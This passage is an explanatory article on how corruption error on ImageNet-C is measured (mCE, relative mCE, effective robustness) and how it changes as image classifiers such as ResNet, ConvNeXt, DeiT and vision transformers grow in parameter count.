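# Corruption error as image classifiers grow in parameter count

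## What is corruption error, and how is it measured?

Corruption error is the share of degraded pictures that an image classifier gets wrong. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category, such as "toucan" or "pelican", from a fixed list. Pictures from real cameras can have sensor noise, motion blur, fog or compression artefacts, and classifiers make more mistakes on these than on the ordinary photographs researchers normally use to test them.

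Larger classifiers tend to do better on ordinary photographs, but does making a classifier ten times larger also improve its results on blurred or noisy ones? Researchers measure both size and error in several ways, and the choice of measures can reverse the answer.

Nearly all the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. About 1.28 million photographs are used for training and another 50,000, called the validation set, for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified validation photographs that a model classifies correctly. Corruption accuracy is the same share on degraded copies, averaged over the kinds and strengths of degradation.

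### Parameters and compute

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns pixel values into a score for each category. Its parameters are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts using example pictures. They stay fixed afterwards. "Size" in this literature nearly always means the number of parameters.

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the picture, so each early unit responds to a small neighbourhood and a given pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then uses an operation called self-attention to mix information between all the patches at once. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer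 in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, in three sizes: Base (86 million parameters), Large (307 million) and Huge (632 million). They point out that every layer of a convolutional network has the picture's two-dimensional layout built in, whereas a vision transformer must learn almost all spatial relations from its training data.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations a network needs to classify one picture, is separate from parameter count. In a vision transformer, it depends heavily on the size of the patches into which the picture is cut. A picture of H by W pixels yields HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224-pixel square gives 196 patches at P = 16 and 49 at P = 32. *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of the widely used PyTorch software library, lists ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, at 86.6 million parameters and 17.56 billion operations per picture.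 ViT-B/32 has slightly more parameters (88.2 million) but needs about a quarter as many operations (4.41 billion), and its clean accuracy is lower (75.9% against 81.1%).

The parameter counts barely differ because, as *FlexiViT* (2022) notes, patch size affects only two sets of weights: those that convert a patch into a list of numbers and those that record where the patch sat in the picture. Going from 16 to 32 pixels adds about 1.8 million of the first kind and removes about 0.1 million of the second, which accounts for the whole gap. Patch size affects compute much more. Self-attention compares every patch with every other, so halving the patch size multiplies its compute by 16, according to *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026). ViT-B's total compute rises only fourfold because, at this picture size, most of the arithmetic happens in layers that process each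 patch separately.

Image resolution also changes how much computation a convolutional network needs without changing its parameter count. PyTorch lists two versions of RegNetY-128GF, both with 644.8 million parameters. One needs 127.52 billion operations, and the other, which takes larger images, needs 374.57 billion. Parameter count is an even poorer guide to computation when comparing different designs. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning standard in image recognition, has 61.1 million parameters and needs 0.71 billion operations. ResNet-152, a later and much deeper convolutional network, has 60.2 million parameters and needs 11.51 billion operations. A plot of error against parameter count alone would put these two networks at nearly the same point on the parameter axis.

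To limit differences other than size, researchers can compare networks within a model family, which share a design and ideally the same training data and recipe. Meta's DINOv3 vision transformers are a recent example. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists four of them, with 22 million, 86 million, 307 million and 7 billion parameters. All four use 16-pixel patches, so patch size doesn't confound the comparison. Compute still rises with parameter count, however, so the comparison measures the joint effect of the two.

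### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard test of corruption error. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation pictures. The types fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, coloured specks of the kind that bit errors cause.
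- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes at five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the picture nearly unrecognisable, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every picture. The validation set has 50,000 pictures (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*), so a full run of the benchmark covers 3.75 million images. The software adds random variation where it can, so no two pictures have the same fog pattern. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture in the Gaussian-noise set also has slight compression damage.

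*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the work, states that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 test corruptions. The 2019 version discourages the practice and asks researchers to declare it. ImageNet-C is meant to stand in for corruptions nobody anticipated, and a network trained on these 15 types would look more robust than it is. For tuning, the benchmark supplies four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Researchers may also use ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and any other training set. The freedom to choose a training set matters especially for large models, because a collection of hundreds of millions of photographs may already contain blurred and compressed ones. Newer benchmarks with different corruptions address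 part of this problem.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average probability that a classifier answers correctly when the picture and the corruption are both chosen at random, independently of the classifier being tested. Adversarial robustness instead measures the worst case, which is the accuracy that remains when an attacker picks the small change to each picture that most harms that particular classifier's performance.

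### From error rates to mCE

Averaging the raw error rates would be the obvious way to score a network on ImageNet-C, and some papers do so. Hendrycks and Dietterich objected that corruptions differ in difficulty, since fog hides an object far more than a change in brightness does. They therefore divide by the errors of a fixed baseline, AlexNet. Write E(s,c) for a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error, or CE, for one type is

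CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores exactly 100 and lower is better. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures:

Relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s,c) − E(clean))] / [sum over s of (A(s,c) − A(clean))]

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the 15 corruption types. It measures how much a network's error rises when images are corrupted, regardless of its error on clean images. The table below gives the published figures for AlexNet and for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25.6 million parameters.

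| Group | Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Blur | Frosted glass | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
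| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |
| | **Mean** | **78.9** | **76.7** | **105.0** |

On Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50 has a CE of 80, so its error is 80% of AlexNet's, or about 70.9%. Averaging ResNet-50's errors across all the corruptions gives a plain corruption error of about 61%, while averaging its CEs gives an mCE of 76.7.

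Relative corruption error subtracts each model's error on clean images before comparing it with AlexNet's. The clean error is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Gaussian noise therefore raises ResNet-50's error by 47.0 points (70.9 − 23.9) and AlexNet's by 45.1 points (88.6 − 43.5), a ratio of 104%. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the increase is about 37 points for ResNet-50 and about 35 for AlexNet, which gives ResNet-50 a relative mCE of 105.0%.

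On the same predictions, ResNet-50 is much better than AlexNet by mCE and slightly worse by relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the drop in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet mostly reflected better general accuracy, and that robustness in itself had "barely changed". For estimating how many foggy photographs a system will misread, mCE or the plain error rate is more useful. Relative mCE measures only how much the fog adds to the error, so a classifier that is wrong about every picture, clean or corrupted, gets a perfect score of 0. Its ordinary mCE, based on AlexNet's error rates, would be about 129. Partly to avoid this kind of result, later researchers turned to effective robustness, which compares a model with others of similar clean accuracy.

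Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions unequally. One percentage point of error on brightness, where AlexNet does fairly well, changes the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. For the relative mCE, the ratio is nearly four, because brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points. SqueezeNet, a very small convolutional network, has a CE of 134 on JPEG compression and a relative CE of 229.

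SqueezeNet also shows why comparing parameter counts across designs can mislead. It has 1.2 million parameters, a fiftieth of AlexNet's, yet its mCE of 104.4 is only slightly worse than AlexNet's. VGG-19, an older convolutional design, has 143.7 million parameters and an mCE of 88.9, clearly worse than that of ResNet-50, which has less than a fifth as many parameters.

### Numbers that cannot be mixed

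The same ResNet-50 predictions can be reported as an mCE of 76.7 relative to AlexNet, a plain corruption error of 61%, or a plain corruption accuracy of 39%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports the accuracy figure for a standard ResNet-50. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) instead divides by the errors of its own baseline model, which therefore scores 1.000. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the average error and the AlexNet mCE, and warns that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C.

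Recent papers can also leave the metric unclear. *DINOv3* (2025) gives its 7-billion-parameter model a score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, in a column whose heading has only a downward arrow to indicate the metric. The score could be either an mCE or a plain error rate, and an mCE of 19.6 would correspond to a plain error of roughly 15%. The paper also lists results for older Google models, but notes that they are not directly comparable because the evaluation protocol differs.

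Some papers use only part of the benchmark. *SwordBench* (2026) runs its main tests on Gaussian and shot noise only and omits the highest severity because it often hides the object completely. Others use CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to 32-by-32-pixel images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2018 that results on images that small do not predict robustness on larger ones, so a scaling trend on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence about ImageNet-C.

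The test procedure can differ too. Rusak and colleagues reached an mCE of 22.0 by letting a network keep learning from the unlabelled corrupted images during the test. Most ImageNet-C scores come from networks whose parameters stay frozen, so ranking the two kinds of score together would be a mistake.

Networks with the same name can have different scores. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on corruption robustness, puts ResNet-50 at 67.98, almost nine points better than the 2019 figure, though both use AlexNet as the baseline. The architecture and parameter count are the same, but the survey's copy has a clean accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 76.1% for the original. PyTorch distributes two sets of ResNet-50 weights with a similar gap, 76.1% and 80.9%, the second from an improved training recipe. A gain of that size, with no added parameters, is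 larger than many of the differences that papers attribute to scale.

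## How can robustness be separated from accuracy?

A classifier can score better on corrupted pictures because it has become better at classifying all pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem with two imaginary models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Model A correctly classifies 80% of ordinary test pictures and 75% of altered ones. Model B correctly classifies 90% and 76%. Model B scores higher on altered pictures, but its accuracy drops by 14 points when the pictures are altered, while Model A's drops by only 5. Taori and colleagues would call Model A more robust.

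Model B is still the better choice for someone who only needs the most correct answers. Separating robustness from accuracy matters to someone who wants to know what a change to a network achieved. If adding parameters raises clean accuracy, and most ways of raising clean accuracy also raise corruption accuracy, then a better score on ImageNet-C is not evidence that size improves robustness separately from accuracy.

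Relative mCE is based on the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy. This drop varies with clean accuracy, even among ordinary models, so taking clean accuracy into account this way doesn't fully separate robustness from it. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how well ordinary models with the same clean accuracy do on corrupted images.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

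ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on clean pictures, acc₂ is accuracy on altered ones, and β(x) is the altered-picture accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. A model with ρ = 0 does exactly as well as its clean accuracy predicts, and one with ρ = 5 does five percentage points better.

Everything depends on β, which researchers estimate from a large collection of models in five steps:

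1. They choose reference models. Taori and colleagues use only "standard" ones, meaning networks that learned from the usual ImageNet training photographs and nothing else, without any technique aimed at robustness. Of the 204 models in their collection, 78 qualify, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a convolutional family that comes in graded sizes.
2. They measure the clean accuracy and the altered-picture accuracy of each reference model.
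3. They stretch both accuracies. On the logit scale, an accuracy x becomes ln(x/(1 − x)). On the probit scale it becomes Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.
4. They fit a straight line to the stretched values by linear regression, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
5. They convert the line's predictions back into percentages. On the probit scale, β(x) = Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(x) + b).

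Accuracy is stretched because a straight line through raw percentages would eventually predict scores above 100%. It would also treat a rise from 50% to 51% as equal to one from 98% to 99%, which halves the remaining errors. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared raw percentages with two stretched scales, logit and probit, on two test sets of newly collected photographs. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 0.98 on raw percentages and 1.0 on either stretched scale. Taori and colleagues used logit and Miller and colleagues mostly probit, but the choice makes little difference.

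### A larger model that stays on the line

Suppose the line for corrupted images has a probit slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.7, and two networks from the same family lie exactly on it.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76% | 85% |
| Clean accuracy on the probit scale | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| After subtracting 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Predicted corruption accuracy, β | 50% | 63% |
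| Measured corruption accuracy | 50% | 63% |
| Effective robustness, ρ | 0 | 0 |
| Drop from clean to corrupted | 26 points | 22 points |

The larger model gains 13 points on corrupted pictures, which benefits its users. Its effective robustness is still zero, because any ordinary model with 85% clean accuracy would have done as well.

The larger model's accuracy drop under corruption is also smaller, at about 22 points against about 26 for the smaller model. Since AlexNet's error rises by about 35 points on ImageNet-C, the larger model's relative mCE would be roughly 62, against 73 for the smaller one. This lower score doesn't prove a gain in robustness beyond the trend, because the drop shrinks for every model that moves up this part of the trend line. The drop is widest, at 27 points, for a model with about 64% clean accuracy, and it narrows as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

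The same line predicts 56% for Model A and 72% for Model B, the two hypothetical models of Taori and colleagues. Model A exceeds its prediction by 19 points and Model B by 4.

The example uses a slope of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, but real slopes on corrupted ImageNet pictures seem to be steeper. Taori and colleagues report the accuracies and effective robustness of three networks, which together imply a logit slope of about 1.4. If the probit line in the example had that slope and still passed through the smaller model, it would predict 68% for the larger one. A larger model that scored 63% would then be five points below the trend, even though it scored 13 points higher than the smaller model.

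### Robustness that helps nobody

Effective robustness can also rise without the model improving. Miller and colleagues describe how replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. Randomising about 11% of the larger model's answers in the example above lowers its clean accuracy from 85% to 76% and its corruption accuracy from 63% to about 56%. The line predicts only 50% corruption accuracy for a model with 76% clean accuracy, so the randomised model has an effective robustness of about 6 points.

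The trick works because guessing lowers both raw accuracies by the same proportion, while the trend is straight only on the stretched scale. Training methods can unintentionally have a similar effect. For example, the collection of Taori and colleagues includes a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with heavy random noise. Its clean accuracy is 53.1%, below AlexNet's 56.5%, but its corruption accuracy is 34.9%, far above AlexNet's 21.6%. It is remarkably robust for a model with such low clean accuracy, but an ordinary ResNet-50 is still more accurate on corrupted pictures, at 41.6%.

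For this reason, Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), which is the change in accuracy on altered pictures when an intervention turns model f into f′. They say a useful intervention should make both positive. If increasing model size counts as an intervention, the larger model in the example has τ = 13 and ρ = 0.

### How well does clean accuracy predict corruption accuracy?

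All of this assumes that ordinary models fall close to a line. Miller and colleagues tested the assumption with more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations. Within each experiment, the models were trained on pictures from the same source but differed in design, random seed, optimisation method and number of training examples. They ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which predate deep learning, to modern convolutional networks. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on a changed test set, then plotted one against the other.

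Much of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C. A linear fit between accuracy on the two sets had an R² of 0.990 for fog, across 790 models, and 0.940 for brightness, across 519. Linear fits were also good for six other corruptions, including snow, frost and defocus blur. Old and new methods lay on the same line.

Accuracy under Gaussian noise did not closely follow the linear trend with clean accuracy. R² was 0.44, so models with the same clean accuracy could differ widely on noisy images. When Miller and colleagues instead used noise whose pixel-to-pixel correlations matched those of CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93, which may help explain why the linear trend exists.

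They also plotted ImageNet models on similar corruptions and found that many of the trends were straighter on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. They left the reason as an open question. The finding is encouraging for the study of large models, because most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C.

Their result on model size needs more care. Miller and colleagues varied the settings of several model types, including the depth of a ResNet (18, 34, 50 or 101 layers) and the number of features in a simpler classifier. The changes moved models along the existing line and did not shift the line itself. This held on four changed test sets:

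- CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy of the CIFAR-10 test set
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories but takes its pictures from ImageNet
- the fog corruption of CIFAR-10-C
- FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite photographs in which the test pictures come from later years than the training pictures

Only one of the four is a corruption, and clean accuracy predicts performance on it unusually well. The experiment also changed depth alongside learning rate and other training settings, so it did not isolate the effect of size. The deepest ResNet was small by current standards. The result supports the idea that a larger model normally moves up the line, but it does not show whether a billion-parameter transformer does so on ImageNet-C.

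### What the ImageNet collection shows

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on two kinds of shift in the test images. Natural shifts are new, unmodified photographs that differ from the original ImageNet test set, such as video frames. Synthetic shifts, which include 38 corruptions, are modified copies of the test images.

The 38 corruptions include only 20 distinct kinds, 18 of which appear in two versions. One version comes from the published ImageNet-C files, and the other is made by applying the corruption in memory, which avoids the files' JPEG compression. The 20 kinds are the 15 main ImageNet-C types, the four that the benchmark reserves for tuning, and conversion to greyscale. Averages over this collection are therefore not ImageNet-C scores. ResNet-50 gets 41.6% on it and about 39% on the 15 standard types.

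Taori and colleagues concluded that changing a network's architecture does not make it substantially more robust than its gain in clean accuracy would predict. The evidence is very strong on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure, where the line for standard models has an r² of 1.00. The published scores on corruptions are more scattered. GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, and VGG-13, a shallower version of VGG-19, are both standard models with almost equal clean accuracy (69.8% and 69.9%). Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by 1.3 points, but their corruption accuracy differs by 10.3 points (38.8% and 28.5%).

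Design may not explain the whole gap, since the collection's ready-made networks come from many sources and were trained with different recipes. Still, when two standard models differ by that much, two or three points of effective robustness on corruptions is weak evidence of anything. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that, for some shifts, the baseline may depend on architecture as well as clean accuracy.

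Training methods can move a network much further from the line. One ResNet-50 in the collection was trained on pictures distorted by DeepAugment, which runs pictures through an image-to-image network with perturbed weights, and AugMix, which blends several simple distortions of the same picture. Its clean accuracy is slightly lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's (75.8% against 76.1%), but it classifies 58.3% of corrupted pictures correctly, against 41.6%. Its effective robustness is 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the test corruptions. All three networks have the same architecture, so size doesn't explain these differences.

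Gains beyond the trend on ImageNet-C mostly fail to carry over to natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. It was higher for two sets of video frames (0.61 and 0.52) and close to zero for ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in varied scenes.

### Objections to a single line

Later researchers have questioned whether a single line can be the baseline for every model and corruption. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) removed between 50% and 95% of the weights from CIFAR-10 networks of three designs and fitted a separate line to each design. Clean accuracy predicted the results on brightness well, with an average R² of at least 0.89 under each of three removal methods, but the trend did not hold for pixelation, Gaussian noise or impulse noise.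 Under one removal method, the average slope for Gaussian noise was −1.16, so networks with better clean accuracy tended to do worse on noisy images.

They then fitted lines to ImageNet models, with and without CLIP. CLIP is a family of OpenAI models trained on 400 million captioned web images that can classify photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. The study's CLIP models were blends of the original version and one retrained on ImageNet.

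| Altered test pictures | Slope without CLIP | R² without CLIP | Slope with CLIP | R² with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| Defocus blur | 1.39 | 0.81 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.73 | 0.65 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

The results for the three corruptions fit a line much less closely than those for ImageNetV2. Part of the scatter comes from a deliberate choice of models, because five of the 33 non-CLIP models came from a leaderboard for corruption robustness and most of those five were trained specifically for it. The line might well fit better if it were fitted only to standard models, as Taori and colleagues prescribe.

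The slopes matter as much as the scatter. In the earlier example, the smaller member of a family scores 76% on clean pictures and 50% on corrupted ones. With the Gaussian-noise slope from the models without CLIP, a larger member with 85% clean accuracy would need about 72% on corrupted pictures to stay on trend. Including CLIP lowers that to about 69%, so the choice of reference models alone changes the required accuracy by about three points.

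Deciding which models count as standard for the reference group also takes judgement. Taori and colleagues include two versions of EfficientNet-B7, although both were trained on images that had been randomly distorted by an automatic recipe. The version trained with AutoAugment reached 84.3% clean accuracy and 62.8% corruption accuracy, while the version trained with RandAugment reached 84.7% and 69.1%. A line through the RandAugment version would set a much higher baseline for other large networks than a line through the AutoAugment version.

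EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment is the most accurate standard model in the collection, so for a network with 88% or 90% clean accuracy, β extrapolates beyond all the reference data. If the true trend bends in that region, the largest models will appear more or less robust than they are.

The relationship between two accuracy measures can be nonlinear. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a "moon shape" in plots of accuracy on a majority group within a dataset against accuracy on a minority group. A straight-line fit overestimates accuracy on the minority group, particularly when the training data contains misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies one category. These experiments concern groups within a dataset rather than corruptions, so they show only that linearity needs to be checked in each case.

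The objection most relevant to large models concerns training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. They used ImageNetV2 as the changed test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when they measured clean accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when they measured it on pictures held out from YFCC.

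The reversal has a simple cause. A model does relatively poorly on clean pictures that don't resemble its training data, so the line predicts too little for it, and an unremarkable score on the changed pictures looks like an achievement. Shi and colleagues propose to control for both clean accuracies, x and y, by fitting a plane instead of a line:

logit β(x, y) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b

The plane removed most of the apparent advantage. For 14 models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness across four natural shifts fell from 5.96 points to zero. For 13 models trained on YFCC, it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. The fit also improved. The largest improvement was in the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

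Shi and colleagues tested no corruptions, so their result does not show that an advantage on ImageNet-C would vanish in the same way. Their method also requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out many of the largest classifiers because they were trained on private collections such as JFT, Google's internal set of labelled pictures. The problem may be milder for networks retrained on ImageNet before testing. In the same study, models trained on captioned pictures fell about one point below the single line on average after ordinary retraining, so they had no apparent advantage to explain.

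Defenders of the line concede much of this. Miller and colleagues state that some shifts have no linear trend, and they limit their strongest conjecture to particular pairs of test sets and to models trained in the ordinary way on one dataset. They recommend that researchers publish a scatter plot of all relevant models along with both accuracies, so that readers can judge the fit. Shi and colleagues intend the plane for models with different training data and still advise using the single line alongside it. They also suggest that researchers not calculate effective robustness when the quality of fit is below a minimum. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude all three corruptions in the table above.

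## What happens to corruption error as networks trained only on ImageNet-1k grow?

Larger networks have often been trained on more images too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. Many designs come in several sizes trained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual ImageNet training set, so comparing those sizes holds the images fixed. In most of these families, mCE falls as the networks grow, but the drop ranges from more than 20 points to almost nothing. A better training recipe can reduce mCE more than a doubling of parameters does.

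### How the disagreement began

Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper contains evidence that both sides of the argument about size can cite. They attributed the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to higher accuracy, because relative mCE had not improved. But in two newer designs, DenseNet and ResNeXt, the larger versions had lower mCE and relative mCE than the smaller ones. The table compares these results with those for pairs of smaller and larger networks among the older designs they tested.

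| Smaller and larger network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 → VGG-19 | 31.0 → 27.6 | 93.5 → 88.9 | 123.3 → 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | 30.2 → 23.9 | 84.7 → 76.7 | 103.9 → 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | 25.6 → 22.9 | 73.4 → 66.4 | 92.8 → 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 → ResNeXt-101 | 22.9 → 21.0 | 68.2 → 62.2 | 88.6 → 80.1 |

In VGG and ResNet, the larger network's mCE was about 1.3 points lower for every point of reduction in clean error, and relative mCE barely changed. The ratio was 2.6 for DenseNet and 3.2 for ResNeXt.

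DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, while ResNeXt runs many small transformations in parallel and adds up the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this feature aggregation, and their results suggest it reduces corruption error even without extra parameters. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million parameters, less than a third as many as ResNet-50. It makes more errors on clean images, but its mean corruption error (mCE) is 3.3 points lower.

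Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether small, simple networks generalise better. CondenseNet, a DenseNet variant that discards many of its weights, had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, well above the 73.4 of DenseNet-121 at a similar clean error. A more heavily pruned version did worse on both measures (28.9% and 84.6). They concluded that shrinking a network does not make it more robust. Larger networks were not always more robust either. VGG-19 is far larger than the heavily pruned CondenseNet and has a lower clean error, but its mCE is about four points higher.

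From the DenseNet and ResNeXt results, Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that networks with still more depth, width and feature aggregation might be more robust. Their evidence was two pairs of networks, each comparing one network with a larger one. Higher clean accuracy alone could also have lowered relative mCE.

### Size series for later families

Later papers cover more sizes and designs. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 networks in the ARES-Bench benchmark. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) measured the eight standard sizes of EfficientNet. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with several design choices taken from transformers.

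For transformers, *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) gives scores for DeiT, a vision transformer with a training recipe suited to ImageNet-1k, and for Swin, which limits self-attention to small windows of the picture. The largest networks come from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), in which He, Chen and colleagues trained the Base, Large and Huge vision transformers in two ways, using only ImageNet-1k. In supervised training, the network learns from labelled pictures throughout. A masked autoencoder (MAE) first learns without labels, by filling in pictures with 75% of their patches missing. The researchers then fine-tune it, retraining all its weights on the labelled pictures.

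| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Known changes within the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 75.9 | 76.7 | |
| ResNet-101 | 44 | 77.3 | 70.4 | |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 78.2 | 69.3 | |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 77.3 | 70.7 | |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.3 | 83.0 | 60.7 | Built for 380-pixel pictures, corruption test at 224 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | under 88 | 84.5 | 59.4 | Corruption test at 224 pixels |
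| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 82.1 | 53.2 | Layer-skipping rate 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 83.2 | 49.5 | Layer-skipping rate 0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 83.8 | 46.8 | Layer-skipping rate 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 84.3 | 44.6 | Layer-skipping rate 0.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | 5.7 | 72.2 | 71.1 | |
| DeiT-S | 22.1 | 79.9 | 54.6 | |
| DeiT-B | 86.6 | 82.0 | 48.5 | |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | 81.2 | 62.0 | |
| Swin-S | 49 | 83.2 | 54.9 | |
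| Swin-B | 87.8 | 83.4 | 54.4 | |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 82.3 | 45.8 | 300 passes through the data |
| ViT-L, supervised | 304 | 82.6 | 42.3 | 200 passes, more layer skipping |
| ViT-H, supervised | 632 | 83.1 | 41.3 | As ViT-L, but 14-pixel patches instead of 16 |
| ViT-B, MAE | 86 | 83.6 | 51.7 | 100 fine-tuning passes |
| ViT-L, MAE | 304 | 85.9 | 41.8 | 50 fine-tuning passes |
| ViT-H, MAE | 632 | 86.9 | 33.8 | As ViT-L, but 14-pixel patches and more layer skipping |
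| ViT-H, MAE, 448 pixels | 632 | 87.8 | 36.8 | Larger pictures |

The figures for ResNet, ConvNeXt-S, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-S come from Liu and colleagues, who report 100 minus mCE. Their scores match those of Hendrycks and Dietterich to the decimal for ResNet-50, VGG-19 and both DenseNets, and those of the ConvNeXt paper for ConvNeXt-B, so it seems safe to combine the sources. Their parameter counts are about 5% lower than those in the other sources, apparently because they treat a million as 1,048,576, and the table corrects for this.

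In every family in the table, the largest network has a lower mCE than the smallest. The difference ranges from 4.5 points for the supervised vision transformers to 22.6 points for DeiT, although DeiT starts from a much smaller network.

The 2019 finding that corruption reduces a modern network's accuracy as much as it reduced AlexNet's no longer holds for these families. Multiplying mCE by AlexNet's average error of 78.9% roughly gives a network's plain error rate on corrupted images. By that estimate, corruption adds about 24 percentage points to the error of ConvNeXt-T and about 20 to that of ConvNeXt-L, compared with 35 for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. Higher clean accuracy may again fully explain the smaller increases.

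### Convolutional networks

ResNet's mCE falls by 6.3 points from 50 to 101 layers, but by only 1.1 points from 101 to 152. Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger model "usually" has better natural robustness than a smaller one of the same design, but they describe the improvement in ResNet as "not very significant". They base that judgement on an average score over ten test sets, including the unmodified ImageNet validation set. This average rises by 3.9 points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, while the score on ImageNet-C alone improves by 7.4.

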